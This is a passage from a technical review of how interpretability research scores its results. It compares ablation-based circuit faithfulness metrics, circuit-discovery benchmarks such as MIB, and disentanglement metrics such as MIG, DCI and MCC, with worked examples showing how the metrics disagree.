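The formulas do not always match the ideas behind them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one component does the whole task. Two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. If the experimenter sets only one of these two to zero, the other ruins the output.

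| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The full model passes all three tests, although two of its three components, +1 and −1, cancel each other out. The circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, yet completing it means removing a component. Minimality also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If +1 and −1 count as a single component, its output is always zero, so ablating it changes nothing and the full model is no longer minimal.

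When K is empty, the completeness formula becomes the faithfulness formula, so an unfaithful circuit always fails both tests, and they are not separate pieces of evidence. Because the completeness test only removes components, it cannot show which ones a researcher should add.

Perfect cancellation is artificial, but GPT-2's negative heads do work against its name movers, so a real circuit could contain components that look essential only because they offset each other. Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should include the backup heads, which do little on ordinary sentences. A researcher could leave them out when describing how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence, but has to include them to predict what happens when part of the model is disabled.

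### Six choices in one ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder latents |
| Kind of part | Nodes (whole components), edges (connections between two components) or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another input (resampling) |
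| Positions | Every word in the text, or only the words at which the circuit is supposed to act |
| Direction | Run a normal input and destroy information, or run an altered input and restore information |
| Set | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the positions specified by the circuit, which most closely matches the original hypothesis. The median score was then well above 100%, meaning that with the rest of the model ablated, the circuit's output typically favored the correct name more strongly than the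 intact model's did.

Other changes affected the score. Ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at the specified ones. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Sentences that mention the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first. The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences used to compute the mean, which was about seven per template in the original study.

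Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that supply that information. Mean ablation over ABC sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The two tests evaluate different claims, and neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues also found this dependence on the ablation in tiny models compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit changed with the replacement value.

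This explanation fits some of the six choices better than others. Whether a circuit includes the components that indicate a name should come next is a question about GPT-2. But no hypothesis about the model predicts that the score should depend on how many ABC sentences the experimenter averaged, so part of the variation is ordinary measurement error.

### Averages and single sentences

Researchers also have to decide how to average over sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. The alternative is to take a percentage for each sentence and then average those. Suppose there are two sentences:

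| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% or 125% |

Averaging before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The circuit therefore appears somewhat weaker or somewhat stronger than the model depending on the order of calculation, and neither figure describes the result for either sentence. On the real IOI data, Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages.

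Scores for single sentences varied widely: the middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the full model barely prefers the correct name, because the score is divided by the full model's logit difference. If that difference is 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 recovers 20,000%. An average near 100% can therefore include sentences on which the circuit scores far above 100% and others on which it fails.

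uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuits do worst. They compared the model's and the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the model's probability for word w, and q(w) is the circuit's. The result is 0 if the two agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. They used resampling to test the IOI circuit and two others, which perform the Greater-Than and Docstring tasks. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. In Docstring, a four-layer model names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they ran a million pairs of inputs, one to complete and one to supply the replacement activations.

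| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI sentences involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, which an average over all sentences would hide. In the Docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement activations from the same input. That input had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the function it was completing had no such parameter. The Greater-Than circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

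Earlier experiments paired each IOI sentence with a replacement that differed only in the names. The stricter test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place differ. Some of the divergence may come from mixing two unrelated sentences inside one network rather than from missing components, but they argue that a circuit should withstand this mixing.

They also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With 1,282 random pairs, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. No number of random samples can bound the true maximum, because a rare sentence outside the sample could always be worse.

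### Scoring a method at every circuit size

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each edge an importance score and keep the edges above some threshold. The threshold determines the size of the circuit, and larger circuits tend to recover more. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, therefore test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. At each size they compute

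f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the logit difference with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than this empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted all the components that affect the output, including those that make the model worse at the task. Each purpose gets its own score. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, then

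CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0.

CPR and CMD can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.0 at every size below the full model, and another's have 1.2. The first method has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0, while the second has a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. CPR ranks the second method higher because its circuits score above the full model, whereas CMD ranks the first higher because its circuits match the model.

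The benchmark's results contain similar reversals. Two of the methods it tested are NAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each neuron, and edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge. For multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, NAP-IG had a much better CPR than EAP (1.87 versus 1.00) but a much worse CMD (0.33 versus 0.09).

However, the two scores in each pair come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues compute CPR by keeping the parts with the highest importance scores, but they compute CMD by keeping those with the largest scores in either direction, which can include strongly harmful parts. For any one series of circuits, CMD cannot be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. NAP-IG's CPR of 1.87 would therefore require a CMD of at least 0.87, but its reported CMD is 0.33. A variant called EAP-IG-inputs, the best method on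 average, had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. Its importance scores are useful for both purposes, but the two results came from different series of circuits.

The integrals also give most of their weight to large circuits. Mueller and colleagues approximate them by drawing straight lines between measurements at ten circuit sizes. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the edges would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last line rises from 0 at half the edges to 1 at the full model. Random circuits score about the same on GPT-2. Circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer, small enough for a person to study, determine less than 4% of either score.

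A method scores better when it uses the same ablation as the test. The benchmark replaces activations with those from a specially altered input. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used these activations to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the search resembles the evaluation. Occlusion gets a perfect deletion rank correlation for the same reason, though its method and metric match more closely. But in a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the version of EAP that used averages recovered slightly more of the correct edges.

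The other models have no completeness score because Mueller and colleagues know of no practical way to compute one without the correct circuit. A drop in performance after ablating a circuit does not show that the circuit is complete, since ablating only part of the complete circuit may have the same effect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark to compare eight new methods from three teams. One team combined the importance scores of several existing methods, and its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, higher than any of the benchmark's own methods. Another team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges that looked helpful in some and harmful in others. The third scored complete paths through the network, which gave an excellent CMD of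 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but a poor 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

Rankings also reversed between metrics in the competition. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the team that dropped unstable edges beat EAP-IG-inputs on CPR (1.22 to 1.05) but did much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. The teams left many combinations of model and task untested, so the comparison is incomplete.

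### When the score prefers the worse circuit

CPR and CMD disagree because they measure different things. It would be more worrying if a score often ranked one circuit above another that was better by the standard the score is supposed to represent. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested for this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model.

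Ablating the rest of the model can make a circuit's score inaccurate because the circuit's components take inputs from components outside it, and ablation replaces those inputs. The circuit then runs under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. One circuit may score higher than another only because it works better with the replacement values.

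Geng and colleagues define a faithfulness score, F, as the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, negated so that higher is better. They compute F on 100 prompts, replacing values outside the circuit with resampled values, averages or zeros. They judge F against a second score, Q, which they compute on 100 different prompts, always with resampled values. Q is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. For the Greater-Than task, Q is instead the share of answers that give a later year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

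They first made circuits without using a discovery method, by editing published circuits for four tasks, including Acronym, in which GPT-2 predicts the letters of an acronym. In each circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from outside it. The table shows how often F misranked two edited circuits for the same task.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zero |
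|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation on Greater-Than, the circuit with the higher score had the higher Q slightly less than half the time. When it had the lower Q, the gap averaged 25.5 percentage points. On IOI, though, using averages as replacement values caused more errors than using zeros. Misranking also occurred in ten small models with known circuits, sometimes with even larger gaps.

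Next, Geng and colleagues ran four automatic discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. ACDC removes edges one at a time if ablating them makes little difference, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. EAP-IG is the EAP-IG-inputs method from the MIB benchmark. The table combines results from the four tasks and gives the average loss in Q, in percentage points, when the worse circuit got the better score.

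| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zero | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

Under resampling, the score preferred the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the difference was usually small. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sources of replacement activations, which gives 300 answers for a task with one answer per prompt, so a loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers. They computed F and Q on different prompts, so chance must account for some of the reversals between such similar circuits.

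Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across all four methods, the KL score misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, a score based on the logit difference 16.4%, and one based on probabilities 17.6%. Across all three replacement values, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss was at least five points in 144 of those.

The yardstick is also a behavioural measure that depends on ablation. Under resampling, F and Q both run the circuit with the same kind of replacement activations, so their results must differ because of the prompts or what they count. F compares the probabilities of all possible answers, while Q counts only the chosen answer, which a tiny change in probability can alter. The 53.4% for zero ablation means that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. This is evidence against zero ablation only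 if resampling is closer to the truth.

Geng and colleagues give some evidence that Q falls as more of a known circuit's edges are swapped out. The published IOI circuit has a Q of 99%. Edited versions average 99% after one edge is swapped and 48% after 75% of the edges are swapped. The evidence is weaker for Docstring, where the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. They accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

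They tested context distortion more directly by restoring some of the original activations. They selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment in which Q differed by at least half a point and F misranked the pair on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they left both circuits unchanged and tried up to 50 random combinations of ablated connections, restoring the activations these would have had in the intact model. A combination counted only if it corrected the ranking on the original prompts and again on the other set.

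This corrected 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to correct the ranking, usually through the inputs to a single component.

The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on a few of the signals entering the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion made the original rankings wrong, because 50 attempts give the search many chances to find a combination of signals that reverses a close comparison. The 96 reversals would be stronger evidence if the same search rarely overturned correct rankings. As Geng and colleagues say, restoring signals is not a better test of circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

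### Comparing two circuits

Researchers also compare circuits by counting shared components, for example to argue that two models use the same mechanism. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Two lists of ten attention heads with eight in common have an index of 8/12, or about 0.67.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found almost exactly this value for two models trained to predict steps in short logical proofs. One was an ordinary network, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They extracted circuits from both, counted the selected connections at each head, and compared the ten heads with the highest counts. On proofs that both models got right, the overlap was 0.666.

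Most of this overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same count, and the software took them in numerical order, which is the same in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, even though the circuits and counts had not changed. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cut-off, and its overlap of 0.00585 was close to the 0.00534 expected by chance.

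They also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups chosen in proportion to their scores. Even a high overlap can be close to the random baseline. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap was about 0.8, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the 75% sparse model.

Low overlap between two models' circuits doesn't prove that the models work differently, because one task can have several faithful circuits with few parts in common. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and what overlap a random selection would give.

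Some of their other findings were less sensitive to these choices. They extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact one that just preserves the prediction to wider ones that include the surrounding connections. For each kind, they compared circuit sizes across models that had started reinforcement learning from different earlier versions. The models' order by size stayed the same when they extracted the compact circuit again or represented attention differently in the wider ones.

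They also used ablation to test a specific claim about the compact circuits. The circuits for proofs that require several logical rules contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, ablating these extra components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

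## Scoring representations for disentanglement

A circuit's score is hard to interpret because nobody knows which components GPT-2 uses. Researchers who study disentanglement avoid this problem by generating images from known factors, such as shape and colour, and testing whether a network's representation keeps those factors apart. In the dSprites dataset, each image shows a square, an oval or a heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions.

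A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks that learns from the images alone. The encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, often ten, and the decoder redraws the image from them. These numbers are called latents, as in a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, one latent would track size and another rotation, so changing one number would enlarge the heart. Disentanglement is the degree to which separate latents represent separate factors. Researchers now also ask whether language models represent separate concepts separately.

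### A score for each new method

At first, researchers judged disentanglement by eye. Later, according to *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), new methods often came with a new metric, meant to show benefits that existing metrics missed. Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score with β-VAE in 2017, and Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score with FactorVAE. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) with β-TCVAE, and Kumar and colleagues introduced the SAP score with DIP-VAE. DCI is an exception, since Eastwood and Williams proposed it in 2018 as a general framework for evaluation.

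To compute the BetaVAE score, the experimenter picks a factor, say size, and generates pairs of images that share it but otherwise differ at random. The encoder converts the images to latents, and the experimenter averages the absolute difference on each latent over many pairs. A latent that tracks only size should show no difference. The experimenter repeats this many times with different factors, then trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages, and the classifier's accuracy is the score.

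The FactorVAE score uses batches of images that share the value of one factor. For each latent, the experimenter divides its variance within the batch by its variance across the whole dataset, and notes which latent has the lowest ratio. A majority-vote classifier then predicts the shared factor from that latent's index alone, and its accuracy is the score.

MIG doesn't need a classifier. The mutual information between a latent and a factor is the number of bits by which knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the factor. For K factors v_1, ..., v_K,

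MIG = (1/K) Σ (I₁(v_k) − I₂(v_k)) / H(v_k)

where I₁ and I₂ are the highest and second-highest mutual information between v_k and any latent, and H(v_k) is the total uncertainty about v_k. SAP has the same form, but measures how well a simple model, usually a linear one, predicts the factor from one latent:

SAP = (1/K) Σ (S₁(v_k) − S₂(v_k))

Here S₁ and S₂ are the prediction scores of the best and second-best latents.

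For DCI disentanglement, the experimenter trains a model to predict each factor from all the latents, and extracts the importance R_jk of latent j for factor k. Then

p_jk = R_jk / (total importance of latent j)

D_j = 1 + Σ p_jk log_K p_jk, summed over the factors

DCI disentanglement = Σ w_j D_j, summed over the latents

where w_j is latent j's share of all the importance. D_j is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. DCI has two more parts: completeness, which applies the same calculation to each factor across the latents, and informativeness, which measures how accurate the predictions are.

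The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) comes from related research on recovering the hidden sources of a signal, and researchers also apply it to sparse autoencoders. It pairs each factor with a different latent so that the correlations are as strong as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max Σ |correlation of v_k with its latent|

with the maximum taken over all possible pairings.

### Modularity and compactness

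Between them, these formulas measure two properties, and a representation can have one without the other. A representation is modular if each latent encodes at most one factor, and compact if each factor is encoded in at most one latent. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) classifies BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement as metrics of modularity, and MIG and SAP as metrics of compactness.

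Take two independent factors, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that each holds one bit. Suppose a representation has two latents, one equal to 2A + B and the other noise. The first latent has four possible values, and each identifies both factors. Its mutual information with A is 1 bit and the noise has none, so the gap is 1. The same holds for B, so the mutual information gap (MIG) is 1. But the first latent is equally important for predicting both factors, so its disentanglement score is D₁ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. The noise has no weight in the average, so DCI disentanglement is also 0.

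The second representation has four latents, two equal to A and two equal to B. The best and second-best latents for A each have 1 bit of information about it, so the gap is 0. The gap for B is also 0, so MIG is 0. Each latent helps to predict only one factor, so DCI disentanglement is 1.

| Representation | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + B, noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
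| A, A, B, B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

MIG and DCI disentanglement rank the representations in opposite orders, although both use the true factors and are calculated correctly. MCC is high for the representation with copied latents because it pairs each factor with one latent and ignores the extra copy. The completeness score of 0.5 assumes that the predictor uses both copies equally.

Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity usually matters more than storing each factor in a single latent. An angle, for instance, is awkward to store as one number, because 359° and 0° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. Storing its sine and cosine removes the jump but uses two latents. When the researchers built such a representation for four angles, it scored 0.0 on MIG and 1.0 on DCI disentanglement computed with random forests. A user can still change an angle alone by adjusting its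 two latents, but not if one latent controls both the angle and colour.

Metrics for the same property can give different scores because they measure it differently. Carbonneau and colleagues gave each factor two identical latents, then four. When DCI was computed with random forests, completeness fell from 0.7 to 0.4, as it should. With lasso, a linear method, it was 1.0 both times, because lasso used one copy per factor and dropped the redundant ones. MIG was 0 in both cases, since it compares only the top two latents. With lasso, pure noise also got a DCI disentanglement score above 0.3, because lasso found a few accidental relationships.

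The two classifier-based scores, FactorVAE and BetaVAE, can miss severe mixing of factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built three latents from three independent factors, with weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Every latent depends heavily on every factor, yet the FactorVAE score is 1. When the first factor is constant, the first latent keeps about 62% of its usual variance and the others keep about 76%. The classifier uses only which latent varies least relative to its usual variance, so it identifies the factor correctly even though 62% is far from zero. Carbonneau and colleagues found a similar failure in the BetaVAE score, which stayed perfect even when every latent was an equal mixture of two factors.

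### Rankings of trained models

Such reversals also occur with representations that trained networks produce. Chen and colleagues looked for disagreements by training 200 β-VAE models and ranking them by both MIG and the BetaVAE score. The model whose two rankings differed most ranked above 75% of the others on BetaVAE but above only 26% on MIG. In that model, only size had its own latent. The latents for position each mixed the horizontal and vertical directions, and two latents tracked rotation, one the mirror image of the other.

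Chen and colleagues conclude that MIG's score was right. The mixed position latents support this conclusion, because mixing is a failure of modularity, which the BetaVAE score should detect. The duplicated rotation latents are weaker evidence, since each may carry only rotation, and MIG gives them a low score because it measures compactness. They also found that the BetaVAE score can rank models differently depending on how many pairs the experimenter averages over, a setting that MIG doesn't have.

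β-TCVAE penalises total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the latents. In the two-bit example, 2A + B and the noise are independent, so their total correlation is 0, while the four copies have a total correlation of 2 bits. The entangled representation therefore does better than the modular one on both the penalty and MIG. Across β-TCVAE models, lower total correlation went with higher MIG, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that independent latents are more disentangled. Some of that relationship may arise because duplicates raise total correlation and lower MIG. β-TCVAE and MIG are less closely related than occlusion and deletion rank correlation, because MIG is computed from the true factors, which β-TCVAE doesn't use.

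Metrics agreed more in the largest comparison than these cases suggest. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and scored them with six metrics. All the metrics except Modularity, a separate score based on mutual information, ranked the models in broadly similar orders. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants but only mild on the other four datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed particularly well, even though MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity.

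This agreement may say more about VAEs than about the metrics. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if there are exactly as many latents as factors and every factor is represented, a perfectly modular representation must also be compact. An extended version of the large study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), raises the possibility that the two properties are essentially equivalent in the representations that VAEs learn. But it also contains a clear reversal between two trained models that look about equally disentangled when someone varies their latents one at a time:

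| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

By MIG, the first model is twice as good as the second, while DCI ranks the second well ahead.

A moderate correlation is also of limited help in choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues chose the method and penalty strength that scored best on one metric, then compared them with a random choice on a new training run. The chosen settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when scored with the same metric on the same dataset. This fell to 62.1% with a different metric, and to 52.7%, barely better than chance, when the dataset was different too.

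Carbonneau and colleagues ran a smaller version of this exercise, training 36 β-VAE models with different settings on images of cars and of toys. Many pairs of metrics gave only weakly related rankings of the models, and some gave roughly opposite rankings. Two people tuning the same method could therefore have picked different models, even if they used metrics designed to measure the same property.

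Chance also makes these comparisons harder. In the large study, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and the method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of each training run. A new method that beats an older one on its own metric may therefore have benefited from both a favourable metric and lucky seeds.

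### Encoders built to test the metrics

Researchers can't use trained models to tell which metric is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the models' latents depend on the factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the encoders themselves. They generated factors, computed the latents with a formula they chose, and scored the latents, so training could not affect the scores. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

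The experiments varied how the factors relate to one another across four conditions, which the paper illustrates with an electrical circuit. Factors can be independent, as when separate sources set the temperature and the current. They can be correlated, as when a thermostat links the two. One factor can determine another, as a resistor's temperature determines its resistance. Several factors can also jointly determine another, since voltage is current times resistance.

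They combined these conditions with nine kinds of encoder. The examples use two factors, T and I.

| Encoder | Example latents |
|---|---|
| Each factor rescaled | 2T, −I |
| Each factor on a nonlinear scale | T³, tanh I |
| Linear mixtures | T + 2I, 2T − I |
| Some factors missing | T |
| Rescaled copies | T, 2T, I, −I |
| Nonlinear scales plus extra mixtures | T³, tanh I, T × I |
| More linear mixtures than factors | T + 2I, 2T − I, T + I |
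| Each factor spread over several latents | sin T, cos T, sin I, cos I |
| Noise | Random numbers |

Joshi and colleagues argue that a good metric should not change when only the correlation between the factors changes. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) fails this test. Suppose the factors are the length and width of a rectangle, with equal variance and correlation ρ, and both latents equal length plus width. These latents don't determine the length and width separately. The correlation of either latent with either factor is √((1 + ρ)/2), and so is the MCC. It is 0.71 for independent factors and 0.97 for ρ = 0.9, though the encoder is the same. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC also approaches 1 for less extreme mixtures as the correlation grows, so it then mostly measures how similar the factors are.

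DCI disentanglement has the opposite fault. It distinguishes mixed from unmixed latents better than MCC, but falls almost to zero with even moderate mixing. A representation then scores nearly as low as a useless one, even if a linear formula could recover every factor from it.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the latents can explain. Correlation doesn't distort R², but only because R² measures whether the latents contain the information about each factor, not whether separate latents carry it. A regression can undo a linear mixture, so R² is the same whether the latents are T and I or T + 2I and 2T − I, and it can't detect the mixing. When factors are correlated, one common metric also fails to detect mixing, and another exaggerates it.

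The metrics also differ when the encoder leaves factors out. MCC stayed at 1.0 when the encoder kept one factor out of ten, because it scored only the matched pair. R² was proportional to the number of factors kept. The paper proves that DCI disentanglement stays at 1 given enough data, because missing factors have no importance and drop out of the average. This contradicts its description of one of its plots as showing a steady decline.

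A representation can leave out a factor without losing information if the remaining factors determine it. R² and DCI scored such omissions correctly when a single remaining factor determined the missing one. When two factors jointly determined it, as current and resistance determine voltage, no metric distinguished the harmless omission from a real loss of information.

Extra latents made some scores too low and others too high. When an encoder spread each factor over more latents, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although the latents still held all the information. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the factors were no better separated. Every metric stayed stable only when the extra latents were rescaled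 copies of existing ones.

Noise should score close to zero, but MCC reached 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many latents as samples. MCC searches for the best match, and with many latents and few samples some will correlate with a factor by luck. For m latents and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate the score of noise as roughly

√(2 log m / n)

They treat MCC as unreliable once m/n exceeds about 0.1, but the formula doesn't support that ratio as a general rule. At a ratio of 0.1, it predicts a noise score of 0.21 with 10 latents and 100 samples, but only 0.02 with 4,096 latents and 40,960 samples. It also predicts only 0.48 where they observed 0.83, so it explains why noise scores above zero better than it explains how far above. Their other recommendation, to report the score of a random encoder of the same size, doesn't depend on the formula.

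These results come from artificial encoders, and Joshi and colleagues did not test how often trained networks resemble them. They also left out discrete factors and encoders with random outputs. But researchers in this area use MCC more than any other metric. Of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

Some recent work reports several scores together. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives MCC with three kinds of correlation, along with R² and all three parts of DCI. This makes disagreements between scores visible, but readers still have to know what each one measures. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tests its method on images with correlated factors, using the FactorVAE score and DCI. With two correlated pairs of factors, the FactorVAE score rose from 0.975 to 0.997 and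 DCI fell from 0.837 to 0.806. The paper concludes from these small changes that the method copes well with correlation. However, correlation can change DCI even when the encoder stays the same, and three training runs per condition are too few to interpret differences of this size.

The list of factors is partly a choice. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that width and diagonal describe a rectangle as completely as width and length do, so a representation that is disentangled for one list is entangled for the other. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that for any set of independent factors, another set thoroughly mixes them and generates exactly the same distribution of images, so researchers cannot tell from the images alone which set is right. Metrics can disagree even when the factors are known, because researchers must also decide whether a factor may occupy several latents,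 whether a latent may mix factors, and how to treat factors that vary together.

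## Scoring concept locations by swapping activations

Disentanglement metrics measure what information each latent holds, but a network can hold information that it never uses. To test whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers change it and check whether the output changes to match. An interchange intervention does this by copying part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Resampling also takes its replacement values from a run on another input, but circuit tests usually resample everything outside the circuit, while an interchange intervention replaces only the activations thought to hold the concept.

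### Swapping the carry digit

The second track of Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark is for this kind of test, which they illustrate with two-digit addition. Suppose a language model adds the way schoolchildren do. It adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they sum to ten or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. A researcher thinks two features at the second number hold the carry, and tests this as follows.

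1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the two features. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry should be 0.
2. Run the model on 17 + 25, where the carry should be 1 and the answer is 42.
3. During the second run, overwrite the two features with the saved values and let the model finish.
4. Make the same change in the schoolbook algorithm. With a carry of 0, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the algorithm gives 32.
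5. Check whether the model's answer is also 32.

An answer of 32 is good evidence because it is wrong for both sums. The answer would have been 42 if the swap had done nothing and 77 if it had copied the whole answer across. The benchmark also includes less informative pairs, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. The algorithm predicts 82 for this pair, but 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so a swap that copied the whole answer would pass too.

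Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass:

IIA = (pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs containing a sum that the model gets wrong without intervention. A low score could mean that the model does not use this algorithm, or that it uses the algorithm but stores the carry somewhere else.

### Distributed alignment search

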